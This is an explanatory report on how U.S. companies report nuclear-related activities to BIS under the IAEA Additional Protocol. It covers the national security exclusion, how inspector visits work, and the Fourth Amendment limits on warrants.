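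Corrections take even longer. A company that discovers a mistake has 30 days to send an Amended Report, unless the mistake is a trivial typing error, which can wait for the next annual report. But the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in a proposed rule of December 2021 that it generally could not process these reports in time for the declaration, because other agencies also had to review the corrections. It considered sending them to the IAEA afterwards impractical. If a factory leaves out half its output in January and corrects the figure in March, the IAEA may therefore still receive the wrong figure in May, even though the factory has met its obligation.

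BIS uses the corrected contact details to tell the people at a location that inspectors want to visit. It keeps reports of new contacts and new owners for internal use and does not forward them to the IAEA. When a company sells a reportable location, both the seller and the buyer must file and say who will report for the year of the sale. A buyer who reports for the whole year must obtain the seller's records.

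In the 2021 proposal, BIS planned to abolish the Amended Report and have companies submit corrections on AP-15 instead, with the same 30-day deadline. This would simplify the list of reports, but BIS did not propose a way to get late corrections to the IAEA.

### Asking BIS whether an activity counts

A company that cannot tell whether its work is reportable can ask BIS for an activity determination. It sends its name and address, the name of a contact person, and a description of the activity detailed enough for BIS to decide. BIS must reply in writing within ten business days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assistance in determining your obligations*. If the description isn't detailed enough, BIS returns the request and says what is missing.

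The request requires more disclosure than the report. A laboratory might describe its research in one sentence on AP-4, but it may have to explain the same work at length before BIS can decide whether it is basic science or process development. A company worried about its secrets could find it easier to file a short report without making a request.

If BIS finds that nothing in a report was required, it tells the sender why and keeps a copy of that notice but no record of the report, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports containing information determined by BIS not to be required*. Reporting too much therefore takes some of a company's time but adds nothing about its work to the government's files.

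A determination is most useful to a company that believes it is exempt. If the company described its work accurately and BIS answered in writing that the work is not reportable, it would be hard to accuse the company of willfully failing to report. The company should ask early, because the regulation does not extend the filing deadline while BIS considers a request. A company that writes in the last week of January may get its answer in February.

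### A university group with private money

Suppose a foundation pays a university group to develop a better centrifuge for enriching uranium. The group begins in September 2026. It spins its machines with sulfur hexafluoride, a heavy gas that contains no uranium.

The university must first check whether the NRC or an Agreement State regulates the laboratory. If either does, the group follows the NRC's reporting rules. Assume neither does. The work concerns enrichment and develops a process, so it is neither basic research nor one of the other exempt subjects. The group uses no nuclear material, and the government does not fund, authorise or control the project. The group must therefore send BIS an Initial Report, consisting of forms AP-1, AP-2 and AP-4, by 31 January 2027.

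The group could write on AP-4 that it is developing gas centrifuge technology for uranium enrichment and testing it with a non-nuclear gas, and give the laboratory's location. It can leave out the drawings, the rotor's speed, how well the machine separates gases, and its results. The university must keep the report's supporting documents for three years.

If the group makes its own rotor tubes, it should also ask BIS about AP-5. The manufacturing list sets no minimum number of tubes and has no exception for prototypes. The 2008 rules do not say that "manufacture" means production for use or sale, though a reader could argue that it does. An activity determination can settle this kind of question.

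The government includes the project in the declaration due by 15 May 2027, unless it applies the national security exclusion. If the IAEA then asks what the group is doing, BIS writes to the university, which has 15 days to answer on Form AP-15.

What the group files for its second year depends on what happened during 2027:

- If the work went on as before, the university sends AP-17 by 31 January 2028.
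- If the foundation's grant ran out and the Energy Department took over the funding, the university sends an Annual Update Report with AP-3, because the research now has government backing.
- If the project ended, the university sends a final Annual Update Report and owes nothing for later years.

If the person named as the contact leaves in June 2027, the university must tell BIS within 30 days instead of waiting for the annual report.

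### A maker of zirconium tubes

Zirconium tubes hold the fuel pellets in most power reactors because the metal absorbs very few neutrons. Natural zirconium contains some hafnium, which absorbs many, so a manufacturer that removes the hafnium is probably making a product for reactors. The APR use the ratio of the two metals as one test. They cover tubes specially designed or prepared for a reactor if the tubes contain less than one part of hafnium to 500 of zirconium by weight and the quantity exceeds 500 kilograms in any 12-month period.

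The 12 months need not match the calendar year. A small workshop that made 300 kilograms in the second half of 2026 and another 300 in the first half of 2027 would exceed the threshold, even if it made only 300 kilograms in each calendar year.

Suppose a larger company opens a tube factory in March 2026. It handles no uranium and has no NRC licence. By the end of the year it has made 40 metric tons, and it could make 60 in a full year. Its Initial Report is due on 31 January 2027 and consists of forms AP-1, AP-2 and AP-5. On AP-5 it gives its name and location, a sentence or two about the operation, its capacity of 60 tons and its output of 40. BIS's list of the information it needs does not include prices, domestic customers, the alloy's composition or how the tubes are shaped.

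If the company sells abroad, its first report is due much sooner. For example, if it ships eight tons of tubes to a fuel plant in South Korea in May 2026, it must file AP-13, the export form, by 15 July, six months before the Initial Report is due. The government must then inform the IAEA by the end of August. AP-13 discloses more than AP-5 does, since the place where the tubes will be used may well identify the customer. The duty to file it is in the NRC's rules, so a company that knew only BIS's regulations would miss it.

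In 2027 the factory makes 52 tons. Because the figure has changed, the company can't file a No Changes Report, so it files AP-1, AP-2 and AP-5 again by 31 January 2028 with the new figure. Most entries are the same as the year before.

In March 2028 an accountant notices that the company forgot to count a second production line. The company has 30 days to send an Amended Report with AP-1 and a corrected AP-5. The correction will probably be too late for that year's declaration.

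### Paper forms in 2026

BIS has planned for years to have companies file online. Its proposed rule of 29 December 2021 would make a web-based system, the Additional Protocol Reporting System (APRS), compulsory for everyone under BIS's own rules and optional for NRC licensees. Each company would appoint an account administrator, who could let colleagues prepare and submit reports once BIS had checked the administrator's credentials. Users could copy entries that had not changed instead of retyping them.

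The government already had an internal system called APRS. In December 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described it as the national database for the declaration, with data from the Commerce and Energy departments and the NRC, though the NRC's own licensees still reported on paper. The 2021 plan would have let companies enter their reports themselves. BIS described its handling of incoming reports at the time as manual.

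In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the system to be available to the public by the end of 2024, but by the middle of 2026 it had still not changed its rules to require online filing. In April 2025 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Where to submit reports* still specified fax, hand delivery, courier or mail. On 25 June 2026 the section headings in the Code's *General Information Regarding Reporting Requirements and Procedures* were still those of 2008, not the ones BIS had proposed for online filing.

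BIS could have opened the system to volunteers without changing its rules, but in July 2026 its web page for companies did not mention such a system. On that page, BIS provided the two handbooks and asked companies to mail their completed forms to Room 4515 of the Commerce Department in Washington.

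## What can the government withhold for national security?

Article 1 of the Additional Protocol lets U.S. officials remove any activity of "direct national security significance" from the declaration before it goes to the IAEA, even if a company has reported the activity to BIS. The same article lets officials keep inspectors away from the activity, or admit inspectors and limit what they see.

### Two rights in Article 1

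The national security exclusion in Article 1.b lets the United States refuse to apply the Protocol wherever it judges that doing so would give the IAEA access to an activity of direct national security significance, or to a place or information connected with one. Article 1.c lets it use managed access for the same activities, for example by covering equipment before inspectors arrive. The government does not have to declare an excluded activity or let inspectors visit it. With managed access, it can declare a place and let inspectors in while keeping the sensitive part hidden.

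Every country with a protocol may use managed access under Article 7 to protect commercial secrets, safety and information that could help someone build a weapon. The rights in Article 1 protect national security itself, and non-nuclear-weapon states do not have them.

Article 1.b refers to access, but it also affects what the United States declares. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the United States will declare only unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. Officials therefore leave out any entry that an inspector could not verify without learning something secret. They might exclude a factory whose entry would reveal nothing secret, because a visit could expose secret work next door.

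Leaving a place out of the declaration also prevents most IAEA access to it. As the United States reads the Protocol, inspectors may visit nuclear sites, mines, factories and research laboratories only if those places are declared. But the IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at any location it names. If it named a secret location, the government would have to invoke the national security exclusion to refuse.

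### Who decides what is "direct"

The Protocol does not define "direct national security significance". The United States has sole discretion over what qualifies, and within the government, the department or agency whose secrets are at risk decides. Linton Brooks of the National Nuclear Security Administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation", and that the IAEA had no right to question it.

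A presidential directive of 4 February 2008 named six lead agencies for the Protocol: the Defense, Energy, Commerce and State departments, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NRC. Any of them can use the exclusion for a place where it has a national security interest. The government presented its general principles for using the exclusion to the Senate committee in classified briefings and a classified study, so outsiders cannot check whether an agency has followed them.

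*Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019), Department of Defense Instruction 2060.03, sets out the department's working definition, which covers any current or former department activity associated with military, national security or homeland defence capability. Its examples include intelligence, training, research, supply and infrastructure. A place can qualify if the department owns, leases, funds or uses it, or once did. Unclassified information can also qualify.

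Read literally, this could cover a university laboratory that once worked on an Army research grant, and the word "direct" does little to narrow it. But the instruction requires military services and defence agencies to approve an entry that has no connection with anything of direct security significance to the department. Brooks told senators in 2004 that the national security exemption was "not a national inconvenience exemption", and that the burden of filling in a form was no reason to use it.

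### The letter of 30 April 2002

Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, on the same day that Powell recommended the Protocol to the president. Brill set out how the United States would interpret it:

- The United States would make "full and repeated use" of the exclusion and of managed access, and would not have to justify its decisions to anyone.
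- It would continue to have undeclared nuclear material and activities, and might exclude some activities even at places in its civil nuclear programme.
- The IAEA would judge questions about the declaration only by whether the information on civil activities was complete, correct and consistent.
- Inspectors would come to the United States to improve their work in non-nuclear-weapon states, since looking for undeclared activities in a country that openly had them would serve no purpose.
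- They would take no samples at any current or former nuclear weapons production site.

The IAEA did not reply. The administration told the committee that it had not asked for an answer and knew of no negative reaction. Committee staff made their own enquiries in Washington and Vienna and found none either.

ElBaradei's silence does not show that the IAEA agreed with every point in the letter. The Senate, however, consented to the Protocol on the understanding that the government would follow the letter's principles, and Congress repeated this in the findings of the 2006 Act, as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large. Officials who interpreted the exclusion more narrowly than Brill had would therefore have to explain themselves to Congress, even if the IAEA welcomed the change.

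### What the Senate demanded in 2004

The Senate's resolution of 31 March 2004, printed in the Congressional Record (2004), attached two conditions and eight understandings. The conditions bound the president. Before he could complete ratification, he had to certify that the government would finish four tasks within 180 days of depositing the instrument of ratification in Vienna:

- put rules on the exclusion into force that followed the classified principles;
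- apply managed access according to guidance agreed between agencies;
- train staff in security and counter-intelligence at declared locations of direct national security significance;
- complete the necessary vulnerability assessments.

The third task is needed even though the exclusion exists to keep such locations out of the declaration. The committee expected some declared places to also contain sensitive work, which the government would protect through managed access.

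In a vulnerability assessment, specialists work out what inspectors could learn at a site and how to prevent it. The committee was worried because few had been done. The Defense and Energy departments had assessed ten Energy facilities in 1999 and 2000, and the administration admitted that the assumptions behind them no longer held.

Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Actions Related to the Protocol Additional* gave both certifications in nearly the Senate's own words. He promised that the work would be done in time; the conditions did not require it to be complete already. The 180 days ended on 5 July 2009, when the first declaration was due. The Defense Department had issued the first version of its instruction on 13 November 2008.

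The understandings also gave Congress a role in later declarations. Before adding a location, the president must notify four committees and certify that the addition will not harm national security. Congress then has 60 days to block the addition by joint resolution. If the president removes a location for security reasons, he must explain why, and the committee expected some of these explanations to be classified. The resolution gives Congress no similar procedure for restoring a removed location.

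### What the Act forbids

Article 1.b gives the United States the right to withhold information, and the Act makes much of that withholding mandatory. The Act's permanent provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bar the government from declaring any current or former Department of Defense or Department of Energy location of direct national security significance, or opening it to inspection. They also bar the government from providing information of direct national security significance about places associated with the two departments' activities.

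The Act also does not authorize disclosing Restricted Data or other classified information to the IAEA. Restricted Data is a legal category that includes information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. A more open administration would therefore need a new law to lift the exclusion for a Defense Department laboratory, or would have to decide that the laboratory no longer had direct national security significance.

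Nationals of countries that the secretary of state has designated as supporters of terrorism may not enter the United States to inspect, and American officials must accompany inspectors at all times. The president must arrange vulnerability and counter-intelligence assessments at least every five years to make sure that information of direct national security significance stays protected wherever the IAEA may inspect.

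Before each revision of the declaration, the president must send Congress a list of the places he intends to add or remove, with his reasons. He must certify that every agency with a national security interest in a listed place has examined it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, expected these checks to be expensive. Its estimate, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in 2004, put the average Energy Department assessment at $220,000, for about ten engineers working for five days. Defense Department assessments would cost $80,000 to $400,000 each, and CBO assumed that the department would carry out 25 to 50 a year, for a total of $5 million to $15 million. The Commerce Department expected to spend only about $1 million a year on training and on its reporting database. These forecasts were made five years before the Protocol took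 effect, but they suggest that the government expected to spend far more on protecting secrets than on running the reporting system.

### Limits on environmental sampling

Inspectors can learn more from samples than from a visit. Dust from a doorstep may contain traces of work in a building they never entered, and covering the equipment inside does not remove those traces. The Protocol provides for location-specific sampling, in which inspectors take samples at and immediately around one place, and wide-area sampling, in which they take samples at a set of places to draw conclusions about a larger area.

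The Act forbids both kinds in the United States unless the president makes three findings about the proposed sampling and reports them to Congress:

1. It is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.
2. It will not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.
3. The IAEA has given the United States enough opportunity for consultation, or the United States asked for the sampling itself.

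The first finding rules out sampling whose only purpose is to look for undeclared activity in the United States. Congress also ruled out two other reasons for sampling, setting a good example and building political support for sampling in other countries.

A technical trial might still qualify, for instance if the IAEA wanted to test new equipment in the United States before using it in a country it suspected of hiding a weapons programme. In 2004 the Senate committee considered such a trial of wide-area sampling. It expected officials to agree only if they were certain that the trial would reveal no information of direct national security significance, and it doubted whether anyone could ever meet that standard.

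### A contractor with two workshops

Suppose a company makes control rods for power reactors in one workshop and submarine parts for the Navy in another, a few metres away. It owns the property and does not need an NRC licence. Only the control rods are on the list of reportable products, so the company must send BIS an Initial Report with forms AP-1, AP-2 and AP-5 by 31 January.

The Navy's concern is that inspectors who came to see the control rods might learn something about the submarines. The Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), and Instruction 2060.03 deal with this in several steps:

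1. The company tells the Defense Department's program manager, the official in charge of the programme it works for, that it has something to report under the Protocol.
2. Under DFARS's *National security exclusion*, the program manager then has two options. One is to carry out a security assessment to determine whether the IAEA could have access, and by what means. The other is to send the Navy's treaty office a written justification for excluding the location.
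3. The department's Nuclear Treaty Manager, who coordinates its reviews, obtains the information that the Commerce Department has collected and passes it to the military services and defence agencies.
4. They have 60 calendar days to approve each entry or ask for its exclusion. If they need more information, they can request it from the company.
5. The Nuclear Treaty Manager checks the requests, combines them and sends the Commerce Department a list of everything the Defense Department requires it to exclude.

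Whether the government declares a workshop or excludes it could depend on how the workshop is laid out. If the control rods have their own entrance and machines, an assessment may find that inspectors can see them without passing Navy work. The government can then declare the workshop and plan for managed access. If the same machines make rods in the morning and submarine parts in the afternoon, covering the machines would leave inspectors little to check, and the program manager has a stronger case for exclusion.

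The program manager must consider former activities as well as current ones. A Navy contract that ended ten years ago could still matter if the workshop contains old tooling or drawings.

Under the instruction, reviewers who lack an essential fact about the workshop must leave the workshop out of the declaration until they have that fact and can decide. This prevents a hurried decision from revealing secrets, but it also means that an activity can be excluded without anyone having shown that it matters to security.

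The tight schedule may make such cases more common. The president must send Congress the list of additions and removals by 16 March, 60 days before the 15 May declaration. If a company mails its report on 31 January, BIS and the Defense Department have 44 days to do all their work, although the instruction allows 60 days for the military review alone. Reviewers who cannot get an answer from the company in time have to exclude the entry.

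A decision to declare the workshop can also change later. If the Navy moves more sensitive work there, it can ask for an exclusion, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. The Defense Department can also intervene during a visit. If its representatives conclude that managed access won't protect the Navy's work and the agencies have no time to settle the matter, they must apply the exclusion until the disagreement is resolved.

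### The company still has to report

Only the government can invoke the national security exclusion. The Department of Defense defines it as a right of any lead agency with national security interests at stake, not of a contractor. A company can explain to the program manager why a visit would be dangerous, but it cannot insist on being included in the declaration, even if it has no objection to inspectors.

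The contractor must also send BIS its report, whatever the Navy decides. Neither DFARS nor the instruction removes that duty, and the procedures in both assume it applies. The program manager acts after hearing that the company "is required to report", and the military reviewers examine information that the Commerce Department has already collected. An exclusion removes the activity from the declaration to the IAEA, but the government still has the company's report.

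A contractor that did not report because its Navy work was secret would take a legal risk. If it had told its program manager about the duty to report, it would struggle to claim later that its failure to do so was not willful.

If the workshop were instead on Navy property and the company ran it for the Navy, BIS's rules would not apply, so the company would have nothing to report to BIS. The Defense Department would not declare the activity either, because it declares nothing under the Protocol.

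The contractor may never learn whether its activity was excluded. The instruction provides for notifying the Commerce Department, other agencies and senior Pentagon officials, but not the contractor, which must prepare its next annual report whether or not the activity was excluded.

### Does the exclusion make the declaration worthless?

The objection to the national security exclusion is that when a factory is missing from the American declaration, the IAEA cannot tell whether the factory does no reportable work or the government has excluded it. Officials decide what to exclude on their own, under principles that the IAEA cannot see. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, such a right would defeat the purpose of the Protocol, since a government like Iraq's could have withheld its secret enrichment plant on national security grounds.

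The administration did not dispute that the declaration would be incomplete. It told the Senate committee that the Protocol was not meant to let the IAEA verify that a nuclear-weapon state's declaration was complete. An undeclared enrichment plant in a country that has promised to give up nuclear weapons may be evidence that it broke that promise. The United States made no such promise, and it volunteered its declaration as an example to other countries and their industries.

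A good answer to the complaint about completeness is that many entries are useful even though others are missing. If the United States declares that it exported reactor tubes to South Korea, the IAEA can compare the entry with South Korea's records, even if the Navy has kept a workshop in Virginia out of the declaration.

The answer is weaker on commercial fairness. Peter Lichtenbaum of the Commerce Department told senators that American companies would have the same protection for confidential business information as companies abroad. Article 7 does give them the same protection, but the national security exclusion can give some American companies an additional advantage. If the government excludes the control rod workshop, its owner avoids inspectors whom a German competitor would have to admit. The owner did not ask for the exclusion and still has to fill in the forms, but inspectors were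 a large part of what foreign industry had objected to.

How much the exclusion matters depends on how many sites do both civil and military work. CBO reported in 2004 that the Defense Department was concerned about laboratories, universities, fuel plants and commercial manufacturers that might be open to inspection, because many of them did work for the department. State Department information suggested there could be more than 500 such sites. The Defense Department expected to assess only some of them, and an assessment can end in managed access. Still, mixed sites were common enough that the promise of equal treatment depends on officials using the exclusion sparingly. Governments would face the same difficulty if they excluded military work from AI companies' declarations, since many of these companies might serve civil and military customers with the same systems.

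Brooks argued that the United States was the only nuclear power to have adopted the whole model text, and that Russia and China had accepted much narrower protocols. He believed the US decision had already persuaded some countries to accept protocols of their own, but conceded that "one can never prove these things".

### How often the government uses it

CBO wrote in 2004 that the Defense Department planned to exclude all of its own facilities, as it already did under the older safeguards agreement. The 2019 instruction keeps that policy.

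It is much harder to say how often the government excludes private companies. The Nuclear Treaty Manager must record the Defense Department's exclusions and send summaries to senior officials, so the Pentagon should have a count, but the instruction does not require anyone to publish it.

The reports to Congress would not give a full count either. They list the places the president wants to add to the declaration or remove from it. If the Navy excluded the control rod workshop in its first year, the workshop would never have been in the declaration, so it would appear on neither list.

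## What happens when international inspectors ask to visit a company?

If the government includes a company's activity in its declaration, the IAEA may ask for complementary access, a visit with as little as a day's notice. The company can refuse, and the government can then ask a judge for a warrant. By 2021, twelve years after the Protocol took effect, the IAEA had made two of these visits in the United States.

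### When the IAEA may ask

The reasons inspectors may visit depend on the type of site. At a uranium mine or a plant that concentrates ore, they may make selective visits to check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, even without a particular suspicion. At a factory or research laboratory, they may visit only to settle a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or to resolve an inconsistency in it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

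The IAEA studies the declaration before it decides whether to ask for a visit. Because "mechanistic or systematic" verification is banned, reporting to BIS does not put a company on an inspection schedule. The IAEA could not, for example, plan to visit every American maker of zirconium tubes once every three years.

Before asking to visit a factory or laboratory, the IAEA must normally give the U.S. government a chance to explain, and the company has the usual 15 days to answer. The IAEA may skip this step if it believes the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for instance by giving the company time to remove equipment.

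Suppose the zirconium tube factory's accountant discovers in March 2028 that its last report left out a second production line. The correction comes too late for the May declaration, which gives the factory's 2027 output as 52 tons, but its export reports show that it shipped 60 tons that year. The mismatch alone proves little, because the factory might have sold tubes left over from 2026. The IAEA asks about it, the company explains the missing line, and the matter may end there. If the IAEA still has doubts, it can ask to see the line.

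The IAEA may also ask to visit a place that is not in the declaration, but BIS arranges a visit only if the U.S. government agrees. If the government cannot provide access, BIS may try to arrange a visit to a neighbouring location or find another way to answer the IAEA's question.

### The first 24 hours

The IAEA must notify the U.S. government at least 24 hours before its inspectors arrive. Suppose it gives notice at 9 a.m. on a Monday for a visit to the tube factory on Tuesday morning. BIS immediately contacts the person the company has named for this purpose, or the alternate, and makes all arrangements for the visit through one of them, under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces.

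BIS also faxes the company a written notice. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Congress' *United States and India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006), requires the notice to give:

- the purpose of the visit;
- the reason for choosing this location;
- what the inspectors will do there;
- when the visit should begin and how long it should last;
- the inspectors' names and titles.

Every visit needs its own notice. If BIS cannot deliver one to anybody in charge, it may post the notice prominently at the location.

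The company has four hours from the fax's arrival to say whether it consents and whether it wants help preparing. If it has not consented by then, BIS will seek a warrant, and it has 19 hours to get one before the inspectors are due. BIS's regulations set the four-hour limit and commit BIS to seeking a warrant whenever a company does not consent. The Act has no such limit and provides only that the government "may" seek a warrant.

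An advance team of BIS officials can help the company with practical arrangements and discuss how to protect its secrets. The service is free, but the team may not be available at only a day's notice. The company must tell officials about any technology at the location that falls under U.S. arms export rules. Inspectors are not allowed to see that technology unless the government has authorised it beforehand.

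### Who accompanies the inspectors

A host team of American officials must accompany the inspectors. BIS or the NRC leads the team, depending on whose rules the location follows, and BIS may invite other agencies to join. The NRC's FAQ page, *Additional Protocol*, explains that federal officials take part to protect proprietary, sensitive or classified information.

The Act requires the government to keep the number of American officials to the minimum necessary. It also bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from visits to private locations. The Act gives no reason for this, but the likely purpose is to assure owners that admitting nuclear inspectors will not also let in officials who could cite them for a chemical leak or an unguarded machine. Without that assurance, a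 company with an unrelated safety problem would have a good reason to refuse consent.

### What inspectors may see and do

The company starts the visit by briefing the inspectors for no more than an hour on the location's safety and security rules. The company may also use the time to correct its reports or propose a plan for the visit. The inspectors can then look around, use radiation detectors, take non-destructive measurements and examine relevant records. They cannot take environmental samples unless the president has made the findings that the Act requires. The leader of the host team consults the company and decides which areas the inspectors may see.

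The company has to provide the documents it used to prepare its reports and somewhere to read them. At the tube factory, these would include production logs for both lines. The following records are normally outside a visit:

- financial data, except production data;
- sales and marketing data, except shipment data;
- pricing data;
- personnel data;
- patent data;
- records kept to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules;
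- research data.

Inspectors can therefore check how many tubes the factory made and shipped without learning what its customers paid. However, the Act lifts this protection where the Protocol requires access. Under BIS's rules, the host team leader can let inspectors see the listed records after hearing the company's views, if this is "appropriate and necessary" for the purpose of the visit.

Under BIS's rules, research data also loses its protection once a laboratory has reported it on Form AP-3 or AP-4. These forms require only a general description, so the university group developing a centrifuge could argue that its test results remain protected. That argument would be weaker for any results the group had used to write the report, because it must show inspectors its supporting documents.

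Under managed access, the host team might remove papers from an office or cover a machine with a sheet. If these measures keep the inspectors from doing their job, the team must make every reasonable effort to find another way for them to do it. At the tube factory, officials could cover the equipment that shapes the tubes but let inspectors see the finished tubes and the production logs.

The outside commenter also worried that the draft rules left unclear who decides what is confidential and how managed access would work. BIS answered that the owner makes the initial judgement and that the measures would depend on conditions at each location. A location does not need a managed access plan before it receives a notice, whereas a site that the IAEA has selected for safeguards must always have one. Not requiring a plan in advance saves work for companies that may never be inspected, but a company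 without one may have less than a day to identify everything it wants to hide.

A company that wants more certainty can ask the government to negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA that sets out how managed access will work at its location. The company can help prepare for the negotiations and observe them as far as practicable. The owner can still refuse a visit after the arrangement is made.

Inspectors may communicate freely with the IAEA's offices during the visit, but they need the host team's consent to take away or transmit any document, photograph or sample.

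After the visit, the IAEA has 60 days to tell the U.S. government what its inspectors did. It must report any findings within 30 days of reaching them. BIS sends the company a copy of the final report, and the company may comment on it before BIS replies to the IAEA. BIS also writes to the company about anything that needs follow-up, such as an error in an earlier report.

### Why an owner can refuse

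The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. It restricts the American government, not the IAEA. But American officials arrange each visit, accompany the inspectors and obtain any warrant, so a court would most likely treat the visit as a government search.

The Supreme Court began to apply the Fourth Amendment to routine inspections in 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant faced prosecution for refusing to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, a court had convicted a man for refusing to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish people for insisting on a warrant, and that this protection also covered commercial premises.

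*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) is closer to the situation of a company under the Additional Protocol. An OSHA inspector wanted to search the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in, although a federal statute allowed OSHA to inspect without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the statute was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed these warrantless inspections.

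The Court did not require the same evidence as for a criminal search. OSHA could obtain a warrant if it had specific evidence of a violation, or if it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral sources. The neutral plan is meant to prevent an official from singling out a business on a whim.

Under the Act, an owner, operator or other person in charge may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government may then ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant.

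The Court does allow inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It had approved surprise safety inspections of mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), so Congress might have been able to authorise entry to uranium mines without a warrant. But the Act also lets their operators refuse consent.

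### Does the IAEA's reason justify a warrant?

To obtain a warrant, the government submits a sworn statement that the Protocol is in force, that it covers the location, and that the purpose and scope of the visit comply with it. The statement must list the items, documents and areas to search. It must also give one of two grounds for choosing the location:

- There is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that required information is incorrect or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of that violation.
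- The choice followed a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria.

If the statement meets these requirements, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The company has no right to take part in the proceedings, which helps the government act within a day.

The tube factory would have trouble resisting a warrant on the first ground, since its own correction shows that the original report was incomplete. A warrant could be harder to get if Korean import records show more tubes than American export reports. That discrepancy would entitle the IAEA to ask for a visit, but the mistake may be Korea's, so a judge might not regard the discrepancy as probable cause to believe that the American company had reported incorrectly.

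A neutral plan, such as drawing sites at random, suits uranium mines, because inspectors may check them selectively without any suspicion. Such a plan is difficult to use for factories and laboratories. Under the Protocol, the IAEA needs a particular question or inconsistency to visit them and may not check declarations systematically. This restriction protects companies from routine inspections, but it also makes a warrant harder to justify.

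The government could argue that "visit every factory whose explanation leaves a question unresolved" is a neutral criterion. A judge might accept this, but would probably want to know how the IAEA decides that a question is unresolved. The Act requires the government to give the judge all appropriate information about the choice of location, and the government depends on what the IAEA has told it.

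Refusing consent could give a company clearer limits on the visit. Under BIS's rules, a company that consents agrees to open any area, item or record that the visit requires, except material protected under arms export rules or for national security reasons. A warrant must list what inspectors may search and name the people who may enter. But the company cannot help write the warrant, and if it refuses consent, it has less time to prepare with BIS.

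### When refusal becomes obstruction

Section 224 of the Act makes it unlawful to willfully refuse, disrupt, delay or impede a visit, but only if the visit is "authorized by this subtitle". The same subtitle requires the government to have consent or a warrant before anyone enters, with one exception for visits at very short notice. Without either, a visit is normally not authorised, so section 224 does not punish the refusal that section 223 allows.

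Section 221 authorises complementary access in general terms, but it does so "in accordance with this title", so the consent rule still applies. Punishing a company for insisting on a warrant would also conflict with *Camara* and *See*, and courts usually prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute constitutional.

The tube factory can therefore refuse on Monday afternoon without giving a reason or risking a penalty. If it still refuses entry on Tuesday after officials have shown it a valid warrant, it risks fines for each day of obstruction and criminal prosecution.

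The Act does not say what happens if a company consents to a visit and then changes its mind while the inspectors are in the building. People can generally withdraw consent to a search, but the government might argue that the company's consent had authorised the visit and that stopping it was obstruction. The company would be in a stronger position if it clearly stated that it was withdrawing consent and left its records and machines untouched while BIS sought a warrant. It would have a much weaker defence if it had consented only to gain time to hide records.

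The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however, says that all facilities reporting under the Protocol "are required to permit" access, and it does not mention the right to refuse. Except for visits at very short notice, the Act gives that right to the owner of any location in the United States, whether or not the owner has an NRC licence. A licensee that read only the NRC's guidance might not realise that it could refuse.

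### Visits with two hours' notice

Inspectors already inspecting a nuclear facility may ask to see another building on its site with two hours' notice or less. The government would struggle to get a warrant in that time. The Act allows it to enter without consent or a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment".

Congress thereby left the constitutional question to the courts. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, the Supreme Court held that closely regulated businesses can be inspected without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial government interest, if going without a warrant is necessary, and if the law makes inspections regular and predictable enough to limit officials' discretion. A private enrichment plant is heavily regulated, and the government has a good case for necessity when inspectors give two hours' notice.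 It would have more trouble showing regularity, because the IAEA deliberately uses complementary access at irregular times.

The exception does not affect a factory that has only declared its production, since the IAEA does not routinely inspect such factories. Even at nuclear sites, it could rarely have applied. *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*, a 2021 presentation by Hanks, an NRC official, lists just one facility under routine inspection, a government plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, by White-Horton and Lane, records that the IAEA also inspected Urenco's private enrichment plant in New Mexico once in 2014 and once in 2015. A request to see another building there at two hours' notice could have raised the constitutional question.

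### Two visits in 2010

Hanks reported that the IAEA had made only two complementary access visits in the United States, both in 2010. Inspectors went to a fuel plant belonging to the nuclear company AREVA in Lynchburg, Virginia, and to Global Advanced Metals in Boyertown, Pennsylvania.

This was far fewer than the government had expected. In 2008 BIS assumed two visits a year when it estimated the burden on companies. The IAEA made many more visits elsewhere, with 140 worldwide in 2017 and 183 in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* counted 149 in 2019, including 33 in Iran. By Hanks's count, none of these 472 visits took place in the United States. The IAEA has less reason to go there, since an undeclared American activity would not break any promise.

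The IAEA has inspected American facilities far more often under the older safeguards agreement. White-Horton and Lane counted more than 700 inspections at about 20 facilities between 1981 and roughly 2017. Most were at Energy Department sites that store surplus military material, so they are weak evidence of how private companies would respond to a request under the Protocol.

Hanks did not say why the IAEA chose the two plants or what the inspectors found. BIS's regulations provide for sending a company the results of a visit but do not require anyone to publish them. It is therefore unclear whether either visit uncovered a mistake in the American declaration.

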